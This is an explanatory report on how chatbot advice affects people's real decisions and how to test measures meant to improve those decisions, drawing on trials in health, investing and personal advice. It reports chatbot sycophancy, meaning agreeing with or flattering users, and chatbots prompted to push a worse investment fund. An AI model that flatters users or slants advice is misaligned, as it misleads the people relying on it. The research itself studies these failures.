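# How to make AI chatbots reliably useful for decisions, and how to test whether a measure works

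## What does it mean for a chatbot to help someone decide?

An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. People use chatbots to draft emails, look up facts and get advice, such as whether a rash needs a doctor, whether to pay off a loan early, or what to say to a sister after a quarrel. Such advice helps if the person chooses better than she would have without it, and even an excellent answer may not lead to a better choice. Researchers and companies have therefore proposed *measures*, which are changes to chatbots, or to the screens around them, meant to improve users' decisions. A measure works only if those decisions improve.

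A large language model writes the chatbot's replies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could come next. The program picks a word, adds it to the string and repeats. Developers set the model's billions of internal numbers in two stages. In pre-training, they have it predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they adjust it to produce responses that count as good, for example by giving it ideal answers to imitate or by having a second model grade its attempts. Developers then commonly evaluate the result with sets of questions that have known answers, or by asking people which of two replies they prefer. Neither method measures what the reader does with the reply.

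### What people ask about

In February 2026, 49% of American adults said they use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 24% said they use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Worldwide, more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT alone, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

How much of this use concerns decisions depends on how broadly one defines the category. Chatterji and colleagues classified 49% of ChatGPT messages, in a sample from May 2024 to June 2025, as "Asking", which they define as seeking information or clarification to inform a decision. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a much narrower category, conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do in their personal lives, and found that about 6% of some 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 qualified. Within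 that 6%, health and wellness made up 27%, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere.

Health is the area with the best survey figures. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that in June 2026, 34% of American adults said they use chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Of these health users, 95% called the information at least somewhat helpful. But they were rating the information, and a survey of this kind cannot show whether those who stayed at home were right to do so.

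Someone who consults a chatbot about a choice but still makes it herself is using the chatbot as a *decision partner*. Anthropic's research on how AI use can disempower people distinguishes a user who asks "should I send this now?" from one who delegates all decisions to the chatbot. In practice, the line between consulting and delegating is blurry. A Stanford University laboratory studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic's summary (2026), people delegated consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of the conversations, yet in nearly three-quarters the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

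### From the question to the consequence

A decision made with a chatbot's help involves five steps. The user describes the situation, the chatbot advises, the user reads the advice and perhaps checks it, the user chooses, and the consequences follow. Suppose Ruth earns £40,000 in Leeds and has a job offer of £48,000 from a young firm in Bristol, where a flat like hers costs £500 more a month. She asks a chatbot whether to accept.

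**She describes the situation.** Ruth types in the salaries and the rents and adds that her present manager is a bully. She doesn't mention that her mother, who is ill, lives ten minutes away, because she doesn't think it is relevant. The chatbot's information is therefore incomplete, and one-sided about the manager. Anthropic found conversations in which Claude agreed outright that another person was in the wrong, with only the user's word for it. People also withhold information on purpose. In Pew's June survey, 26% of the health users would be uncomfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot. Two measures apply at this step: a *clarifying question* before the advice ("Does anyone in Leeds depend on you?"), or a *disclosure of missing information*, in which the chatbot states what it does not know and how that could change the advice.

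**The chatbot advises.** It wrongly tells Ruth that she will be £2,000 a year better off because it subtracts £6,000 of extra rent from £8,000 of extra pay without deducting tax. Income tax and National Insurance take about 28% of the raise, leaving her £5,760, so she would be £240 worse off after the higher rent. A wrong figure does more damage when the chatbot states it with full confidence. *Calibration* addresses this by matching the chatbot's stated confidence to the share of its answers that prove correct. The advice can also go wrong through *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. Ruth sounds keen on Bristol, so the chatbot favours it too. An automated classifier at Anthropic flagged sycophantic behaviour in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. Developers can try to train models not to behave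 this way.

**Ruth reads the advice and may or may not check it.** A minute with a tax calculator would expose the error. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, taken from two collections of real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT and similar products. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in only 28.7% of them. The answers did not make checking easy, since 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true rate of checking could be higher, because Biswas and Lin had only the user's next message to judge from. If Ruth opened the tax calculator in another window and then carried on with the conversation, they would have counted her as accepting the answer. The measures at this step are warnings, explanations and sources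 that a reader can open.

**She chooses.** By now Ruth may go along with the reply without having worked out what she thinks. *Cognitive forcing* is an interface design that makes users reason or commit to a view before they see or accept advice. It might have Ruth first write down her leaning and her reasons. A *challenge mode* is a setting in which the chatbot questions or argues against the user's leaning. There is some evidence that people act on chatbots' advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, run mainly by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which people talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, about health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, though the share was lower for careers, at 64.8%. When an automated grader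 rated the advised action as high-stakes, more than 60% still reported taking it. These figures are self-reported, and "following advice" could mean anything from updating a CV to moving to Bristol.

**The consequences follow.** Ruth moves, or stays, and finds out what the job, the rent and the distance from her mother are like to live with. No measure applies at this step, because the conversation is over. The earlier steps matter because of this one, but companies see little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. *Outcome-based evaluation* means judging a measure by users' choices and their consequences, rather than by ratings or the chatbot's answers alone. Luettgau and colleagues did follow people up, and found that the personal advice, which many reported taking, made no lasting difference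 to well-being compared with a chat about hobbies.

A measure can improve the step it targets without changing any later step. For example, the chatbot might ask about Ruth's mother and get the tax right, but Ruth might skim the reply and accept the job because she has already told her friends she is leaving.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Suppose Ruth does everything well. She finds out that about one in ten firms like this one fails within a year, and she estimates that losing the job and moving back would cost her £10,000. The expected loss is £1,000, and getting away from her manager is worth far more than that to her, so she accepts. Eight months later the firm loses its main client and closes.

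Ruth made a good decision and was unlucky. *Decision quality* is how good a choice was given what the person could know when she made it, not how it turned out. A poor decision that turns out well is more dangerous because nobody notices it. Suppose a man with crushing chest pain asks a chatbot, stays at home, and turns out to have had heartburn. His decision was poor but did him no harm, and he may do the same next time.

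"Could know" covers more than what Ruth knew at the time. If the firm's published accounts showed that it was running out of money, and she could have read them in ten minutes, not reading them was a flaw in the decision.

A single person's outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether a measure works. Across several hundred people, luck tends to even out. If those who had the measure do better on average than comparable people who did not, a plausible reason is that they made better choices.

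Some decisions have a checkable answer, others depend on what the person cares about, and most involve both. Ruth can check whether the move leaves her with more money after tax and rent. But how much an hour with her mother each evening should weigh against a better manager depends on her values, and two sensible people with the same facts could choose differently without either being mistaken. Voting involves both kinds of question too. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of American adults said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Of this group, 76% wanted to know where candidates stand on the issues, which they can look up, and 40% wanted suggestions for how to make their vote choices, which have no single correct answer. An evaluator can still check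 whether the voter had the candidates' positions right and whether the vote fits the voter's priorities, but marking the vote itself as correct or incorrect would only measure agreement with the evaluator.

### Relying on advice

*Reliance* means acting on the chatbot's advice. Biswas and Lin distinguish it from trust, following research on how people work with machines, which treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. One can occur without the other, so Ruth may call chatbots unreliable and still plan her budget around the £2,000.

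If she does, that is *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong advice. If the chatbot had instead calculated the tax correctly and told her she would be £240 worse off, and she had dismissed it because she assumed an £8,000 raise must outweigh the higher rent, that would be *underreliance*, which means rejecting correct advice. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. A measure that only makes users more suspicious will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so a test that counts only overreliance will make the measure look better than it is.

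The 75.6% who followed GPT-4o's advice may therefore have been overreliant or appropriately reliant. To know which, one would need to know how often the advice was right for the person who received it. Luettgau and colleagues did check for safety and found that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially contained harmful advice, which their filter blocked, but harmless advice can still be wrong for Ruth. When a question depends on values, "correct" has no clear meaning, so "overreliant" and "appropriately reliant" apply only to the factual parts of the answer.

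### How to read an experiment

In a *randomised experiment*, chance decides which participants get which treatment. This makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the treatment. Luettgau and colleagues randomised 2,302 people this way. They also found that people whose conversations contained more suggestions were more likely to follow the advice, but they warn against reading this as cause and effect because they had not assigned the number of suggestions by chance. People already eager to act may have drawn more suggestions from the chatbot.

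A *control group* goes without the treatment and shows what would have happened anyway. In this trial, the control group talked to the chatbot about hobbies or interests, and 59.5% reported following its advice, compared with 75.6% of those in the personal-advice sessions. The personal-advice sessions therefore raised the rate by about 16 percentage points. Because the control group also used a chatbot, the trial does not show how people would have fared without one.

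A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that shows how much chance could have affected it. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. Luettgau and colleagues use a Bayesian counterpart, which can be read in much the same way. Their interval for the 16-point difference runs from 10 to 22 points. They also found that giving the chatbot access to participants' personal details raised advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval for that increase runs from 0.2 to 8 points, so the true effect could be sizeable or close to zero.

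When studies use different scales, researchers often express effects in *standard deviations*. The standard deviation describes how widely individuals' scores spread around the average, and the effect is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores on a well-being questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points and a measure raises the average by 2 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 58% of it.

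## Do people decide better with a chatbot than without one?

Before asking whether a measure helps, we need to know how well people decide with an ordinary chatbot and how well they would have decided without it. Ruth's chatbot left out tax, but if she would otherwise have asked a friend who left out both tax and rent, she was still better informed with the chatbot.

Few studies make this comparison. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found 96 articles on the public's use of chatbots to look up health information. Most of them graded the chatbot's answers or asked users what they thought, and few observed what users did. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a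 medical appointment. Users of the two purpose-built versions felt prepared more often than users of a plain one. Although the trial was large, everyone had a chatbot, so it cannot show whether any of the three works better than a handwritten list.

The experiments that compare people with and without a chatbot have conflicting results, and the reasons for the conflict are more useful than any average.

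### Choosing where to seek care

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision many people take to chatbots, which is whether to seek medical care and how urgently. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, had three doctors write ten short scenarios, such as a persistent headache, with some details about the patient's life and medical history. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five next steps was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

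The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each got a different chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, until every group had produced 600 responses. In each response, the participant chose one of the five steps and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Naming any one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct.

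The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right step in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group was better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if the chatbot users succeeded at most 34.5% of the time, the control group succeeded at most about 48% of the time. Bean and colleagues found no significant difference between the control group and any of the chatbot groups in the choice of step. Across all four groups, 43% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for blind guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how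 urgent the case was.

The chatbots made no detectable difference to people's decisions about what step to take, but they did worsen people's understanding of what might be wrong. That understanding matters too, but its decline doesn't show that people made worse medical decisions, because someone can have the wrong illness in mind and still choose to go to hospital.

The models also had much less room to improve users' choice of step than their naming of conditions. If every user had copied the model's answer, the share of right choices of step would have risen from about 43% to about 56%, because the models were wrong nearly half the time. Copying would have almost tripled the success rate for naming conditions.

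### Where the right answer got lost

A model could name the condition 95% of the time, but its users could do so only about a third of the time. To find out why, Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions the chatbots had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
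| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Averaged over the three models, the success rate was about 26 percentage points lower in conversations with users than when the models had the full scenario. It was at least another 34 points lower in the users' final answers. So the larger loss came after the chatbot had already mentioned something relevant.

The researchers closely read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, which partly explain the first loss. In 16 of the 30, the user's first message included only some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which left the chatbot little room to suggest anything else. One user deliberately withheld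 information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In another two, it focused on a single term in the user's message that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended that a user in Britain call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. In the most alarming case, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

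The second loss is clearer in the numbers than in the transcripts. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users were barely able to tell the good suggestions from the bad. One user explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

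These results may not fully carry over to someone with a real headache. Participants were paid a flat £2.25 to read about an imaginary illness, and a person in pain would probably try harder. She would also know more about her symptoms than a paragraph of text could convey, though she might still not know which of them mattered. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. The versions that interviewed the user before suggesting a diagnosis were more accurate than the version that let the user lead, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash without special instructions. This is consistent with the first of the two losses but has no bearing on the second, because the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses and not what people did about them.

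The study's age is a more serious problem. The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three models it tested are now far behind the best available. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit, because in their data neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people would do. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South and found that the share of high-risk answers rose with each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. People may have brought harder questions to the later models, which would explain some of the rise, and these are again ratings of answers rather than of users' decisions, but the trend gives no reason to think that newer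 models have solved the problem.

### When people do take the advice

Although users lose much of what a medical chatbot offers them, an experiment on investments found that chatbots can have a substantial influence on decisions. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to set up a savings plan and then choose between two funds that track the same fictional share index. Fund A charges 2 units on every purchase and takes 9% of the final value, while Fund B charges 6 units and takes 3%.

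Which fund is better depends on how much one invests each time. If someone puts in 45 units, Fund A invests 43 and lets her keep 91% of their final value, which is 39.13 units before any growth. Fund B invests 39 and lets her keep 97%, which is 37.83. Fund B becomes better at a point between 66 and 67 units, and at 100 units it gives her 91.18 to Fund A's 89.18. Because both funds track the same index, growth multiplies both figures equally, and the better fund stays better whatever the market does. Each choice is therefore right or wrong when the investor makes it, regardless of luck or her attitude to risk.

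The experiment took place in April and May 2026 with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Of the 3,700 people in the final sample, 2,300 made the investment decision and the rest played advisers or banks. A random draw determined which fund the adviser would promote. One group of investors got advice from a chatbot presented as a neutral adviser. A second group used a chatbot presented as their bank's, and knew that the bank might profit from their choice. A third group got advice from other participants, who earned a commission if the investor chose the fund they were promoting.

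| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Depending on its instructions, the neutral chatbot raised that share by more than 23 points or lowered it by more than 29. Knowing about the bank's interest made no measurable difference.

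No group in this experiment had a chatbot that was free to recommend either fund on its merits, so the study does not directly test whether an ordinary chatbot helps. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model neutrally, with no investors involved, it identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trials. An honest version would probably have produced results close to the 87%. In their experiment on agreeable chatbots, discussed later, Conlon and Schwardmann did report a gain in accuracy from advice that the chatbot had not been told to slant.

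The stakes were also tiny. Participants' earnings depended on their choice, but at the experiment's exchange rate, picking the wrong fund would have cost the 45-unit investor about 4p on average and the 100-unit investor about 6p. With so little to lose, many people may have followed the chatbot to avoid the arithmetic, whereas someone investing her pension might check more carefully.

Chatbots can also change decisions with much more at stake. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a month-long experiment in June 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. When patients booked outpatient appointments online, a randomly chosen group received a link to a chatbot they could consult before the visit. The chatbot was a general-purpose model that a start-up had adapted for health questions. The researchers do not name the model. The main comparison covers 11,666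 visits.

Among patients who did not receive the chatbot link, doctors prescribed something in 87% of visits, and 23% of visits included a diagnostic test. Among patients who received the link, the prescription rate was 4.6 percentage points lower and the testing rate was 2.7 points higher. These differences look small because only about 17% of patients with the link used the chatbot. If the link had no effect on patients who ignored it, the whole effect came from that 17%. Dividing each difference by 0.17 then gives a drop of about 27 points in prescriptions and a rise of about 16 points in tests among patients who used the chatbot.

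The conversations explain the direction of the change. Patients seldom brought up medication, but the chatbot mentioned it in more than half of its replies, usually with a caution. It attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it discussed tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company may get into trouble over a drug its chatbot recommended but is unlikely to over an unnecessary blood test. This is an inference about motives, and concern for patients would explain the drug warnings equally well.

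It is uncertain whether the patients were better off. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so some of the prescriptions they didn't get were probably unnecessary. Others may have been appropriate, and some of the extra tests may have been a waste of money. Patients with the link were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the difference was only marginally significant and they may have gone elsewhere. In a follow-up survey, they were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions, though only 13% of all patients replied. If the hospital had judged the chatbot by satisfaction, it would have considered the chatbot a failure, perhaps wrongly.

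### Personal problems and questions of value

In the fund experiment, the researchers could mark each choice as right or wrong, but nobody can do that for most personal problems. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, in which 75.6% reported following GPT-4o's suggestions, therefore measured how people felt afterwards. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, job satisfaction and similar matters into a single well-being score, which they measured before the conversation, just after it and at the follow-up two to three weeks later.

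Just after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 points lower than those who had chatted about hobbies, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.15. Part of that gap arose because chatting about hobbies temporarily improved people's mood. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 points, and the interval included zero. Between 6% and 8% of people deteriorated noticeably on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, but the rate was much the same in every group.

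In the trial, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions improved more than people who ignored them, both for personal advice (by 0.11 points at the follow-up) and for tips about hobbies (by 0.17 points). A company could easily advertise the result for personal advice, but the most likely explanation is that people who were ready to make changes both took up suggestions and felt better, whatever the suggestions were about. They may also have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

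These results don't show that the advice was useless. Both groups had a chatbot, and people with no one to talk to might have done worse than either. Well-being after three weeks is also a crude measure of whether a decision was good. Someone who took GPT-4o's advice to leave a bad job could be poorer and more anxious at the follow-up but glad a year later that they left.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included a group without an adviser and measured an actual choice. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a fellow participant, and a third with nobody. After exclusions, 572 people remained, of whom about 420 made the decision and the rest acted as advisers.

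People who talked to the chatbot gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to a human gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. That alone doesn't prove that advice had no effect, so Maier and colleagues also calculated how much more likely the data were if there was no difference than if there was one. The data were about five times as likely when comparing the chatbot with the human adviser, but only 2.4 times as likely when comparing it with no advice. The second figure is only weak evidence of no difference, so the chatbot may still have modestly reduced giving.

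Yet participants rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers and its advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing, which are very large differences by the standards of psychology. The chatbot also wrote about eight times as many words as a human adviser and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. A company that tested this chatbot by asking users how good the advice was would have concluded that it had built an excellent adviser, even though there was no sign in the donations that the advice had any effect.

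People trusted the chatbot a great deal, but it had little influence on their decisions because, for the most part, it didn't ask them to do anything different. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the entire £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it adjusted to the user. When it suggested an amount at all, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It affirmed what the user was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. The procedure may also have contributed, since people in the two advice groups had to state a figure before the conversation began and may have been reluctant to change it.

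### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. The Oxford control group had the internet and the NHS website, while the unadvised investors had only the fee schedules, so a chatbot could easily improve on what the investors had without improving on what the Oxford group had. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continuously updated synthesis of experiments on people working with many kinds of AI systems, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

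The relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot is what she would do otherwise. In Britain she may well use a search engine, so the Oxford control group is a sensible one. In the Sichuan hospital, patients often have no alternative to the chatbot, because a consultation lasts about nine minutes and they have no family doctor to ask first.

The tasks also differed in how much the user had to do. In the fund experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot the investor's exact contribution and both sets of fees, so she couldn't leave anything out, and she only had to learn the name of a fund from the conversation. In the Oxford trial, participants had to pick the important symptoms out of a page of detail, type them in, and then sort through several possible diagnoses. Most real decisions are more like the Oxford task. Ruth has to work out what to tell the chatbot about her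 life, and she gets back several paragraphs of considerations.

The last difference is whether people can judge the advice they get. In the fund experiment, 87.2% accepted the neutral chatbot's recommendation when it was right, and 65.6% accepted it when it was wrong. People rejected bad advice somewhat more often than good, but most still followed it. At these acceptance rates, whether a chatbot helps depends mostly on how often it is right. Suppose it recommends the better fund a proportion *p* of the time, and people respond to an honest mistake as they did to deliberate persuasion. They would then choose the better fund 87.2*p* + 34.4(1 − *p*) per cent of the time, compared with 63.7% without advice. The chatbot would therefore improve decisions on average if it were right more than about 55% of the time.

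A chatbot has to be right much more often to help people who already decide well than to help people who don't. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a press release about the same experiment, splits the results by investment size. Of those who invested larger amounts, more than 87% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after misleading advice. Even if good advice had led all of them to the right answer, the chatbot would have had to be right at least 74% of the time to avoid making this group worse off. Of those who invested smaller amounts, only about 28% chose correctly without advice, and good advice from the neutral chatbot raised that to more than 74%.

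The University of Bayreuth points out that the larger investors tended to have more financial knowledge, but at least part of their success has a simpler explanation. The fund with the 3% fee is better for large investments, and the one with the 9% fee is better for small ones. If the press release divides the groups at the investment size where the better fund changes, about 87% of the large investors and 72% of the small investors chose the 3% fund without a chatbot. Many people in both groups may have just picked the lower percentage. That rule happened to be right for the large investors, but it gave them no way to answer a chatbot that argued fluently for the other fund.

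## How can one tell whether a decision got better?

An honest chatbot in the fund experiment would have needed to be right more than about 55% of the time to improve people's choices. The arithmetic behind that estimate works for any decision with a checkable answer. We can also use it to see how a measure can make users more careful but their decisions worse.

### Counting right answers

Four quantities determine how often users end up with the right answer:

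- *p*, the share of the chatbot's advice that is correct
- *a*, the share of correct advice that users accept
- *b*, the share of wrong advice that users accept
- *r*, the chance that a user who rejects wrong advice then finds the right answer

A user can get the right answer by accepting correct advice, which happens in a share *p·a* of cases. She can also receive wrong advice, reject it and find the right answer some other way, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)·*r*. Adding the two gives

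accuracy = *p·a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)·*r*

Overreliance is *b*, and underreliance is 1 − *a*. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) analyses yes-or-no decisions, where *r* is 1 because rejecting one answer leaves only the other. The same was true of the choice between two funds. Ruth's budget is different because, if she rejects the chatbot's figure, she still has to work out the right one and could get that wrong too.

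The formula assumes that each question has only one acceptable answer, so rejecting correct advice always leads to a mistake. And *p* has to describe the advice people actually receive. In the Oxford trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition far less often in conversation with users than when the researchers gave the models the whole case.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot budgeting questions like Ruth's, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Users accept 90% of the correct advice, which produces 630 right answers. They also accept 80% of the wrong advice. Half of the 60 people who reject it go on to find the right answer, which adds 30. In total, 660 people, or 66%, get the right answer.

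The company now warns users in every reply that chatbots make mistakes. Overreliance drops a lot, as users accept only 50% of the wrong advice, but they also accept only 75% of the correct advice, and accuracy falls to 60%. Suppose the company instead uses a selective cue, which flags only the replies most likely to be wrong. Users again accept 50% of the wrong advice, but they still accept 88% of the correct advice, and accuracy rises to 69.1%.

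| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy when 70% of advice is correct | Accuracy when 90% of advice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 90% | 80% | 66.0% | 82.0% |
| General warning | 75% | 50% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Selective cue | 88% | 50% | 69.1% | 81.7% |

If a measure lowers *a* by Δ*a* and *b* by Δ*b*, it costs *p*·Δ*a* in right answers and gains (1 − *p*)·*r*·Δ*b*. It therefore improves accuracy only if

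Δ*b* / Δ*a* > *p* / ((1 − *p*)·*r*)

With the 70% chatbot, the right-hand side is about 4.7. For every percentage point by which a measure lowers users' acceptance of correct advice, it therefore has to lower their acceptance of wrong advice by about 4.7 points. The general warning lowers it by 2 points and the selective cue by 15, so only the selective cue meets the threshold.

The required ratio rises steeply as chatbots improve, because there is more correct advice to lose and less wrong advice to catch. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 18, so even the selective cue does slightly more harm than good. The general warning lowers accuracy by 12 points, twice as much as before, and would help only if the chatbot were wrong more than half the time. This calculation assumes that users' behaviour and *r* stay constant, which may not be realistic. A better chatbot's remaining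 mistakes are probably on harder questions, which would lower *r* and make warnings even more harmful.

Measures can also work by raising *r*. If the general warning came with a tax calculator that always led people to the right answer once they had rejected the wrong one, accuracy would be 67.5%, slightly better than with no measure. The calculator alone would raise accuracy to 69%, provided people rejected as much wrong advice as before.

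How often people accept an AI's advice is a poor measure of how well they decide. Schoeffer and colleagues consider yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its advice. If people accept exactly the correct advice, they are right every time. If they can't tell correct advice from wrong, they are right 58% of the time. If they reject only correct advice, they are right 40% of the time. People who can't tell the difference would do best to accept all the advice, which would make them right 70% of the time. In a small experiment, luck can easily hide this. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that with ten questions, people who accept seven answers at random have an 18.3% chance of outperforming the AI.

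### Mistakes that do unequal harm

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so someone in the Oxford trial who chose accident and emergency when the doctors judged that an ambulance was needed scored no better than someone who chose to stay at home. To account for consequences, an evaluator can assign a harm score to each type of mistake, multiply it by how often the mistake occurs, and add up the results.

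In the invented example without a measure, 70 of the 1,000 people reject correct advice, 240 accept wrong advice, and 30 reject wrong advice but make a different mistake. With the general warning, the numbers are 175, 150 and 75. Suppose the questions are about which painkiller to take. The painkillers the chatbot wrongly suggests react badly with the user's other medicines, while other mistakes only leave her with a less effective pill. If accepting wrong advice does 5 units of harm and any other mistake does 1, the warning reduces total harm from 1,300 units to 1,000, even though it increases the number of mistakes from 340 to 400. The warning would reduce total harm if accepting wrong advice did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as another mistake.

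Now suppose the questions are about where to seek care, and the chatbot's only errors are being too cautious. A user who accepts wrong advice wastes an afternoon on an unnecessary visit, but one who rejects correct advice could stay at home with a stroke. If rejecting correct advice does 5 units of harm and any other mistake does 1, the same warning raises total harm from 620 units to 1,100.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest another way to weight errors, the F-score. It combines the share of accepted advice that is correct with the share of correct advice that people accept. A parameter sets how much each share counts, so evaluators can, for example, treat accepting wrong advice as worse than rejecting correct advice. But it is hard to say what a given setting means for a patient or an investor. Losses in pounds or days of illness are easier to argue about. Evaluators should set these losses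 before seeing the results so that they can't pick weights that favour their measure.

### Whether the advice changed anyone's mind

Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with offers like Ruth's that they will be better off after the move, and is wrong every time. Sixty of them already thought they would be better off and don't change their minds. Of the 40 who had worked out the right answer, 20 switch to the chatbot's answer. Eighty people accepted wrong advice, so overreliance is 80%, but the chatbot misled only 20 of them. The other 60 would probably have made the same mistake without it.

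To separate these groups, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer before and after they see the advice. They leave out cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice, since nobody can tell whose judgement the person then relied on. From the remaining cases they calculate two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of people who switch to the right answer, out of those who start with a wrong answer and receive correct advice.
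- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of people who keep the right answer, out of those who start with it and receive wrong advice.

In the example, relative self-reliance is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Nobody received correct advice, so relative AI reliance cannot be calculated.

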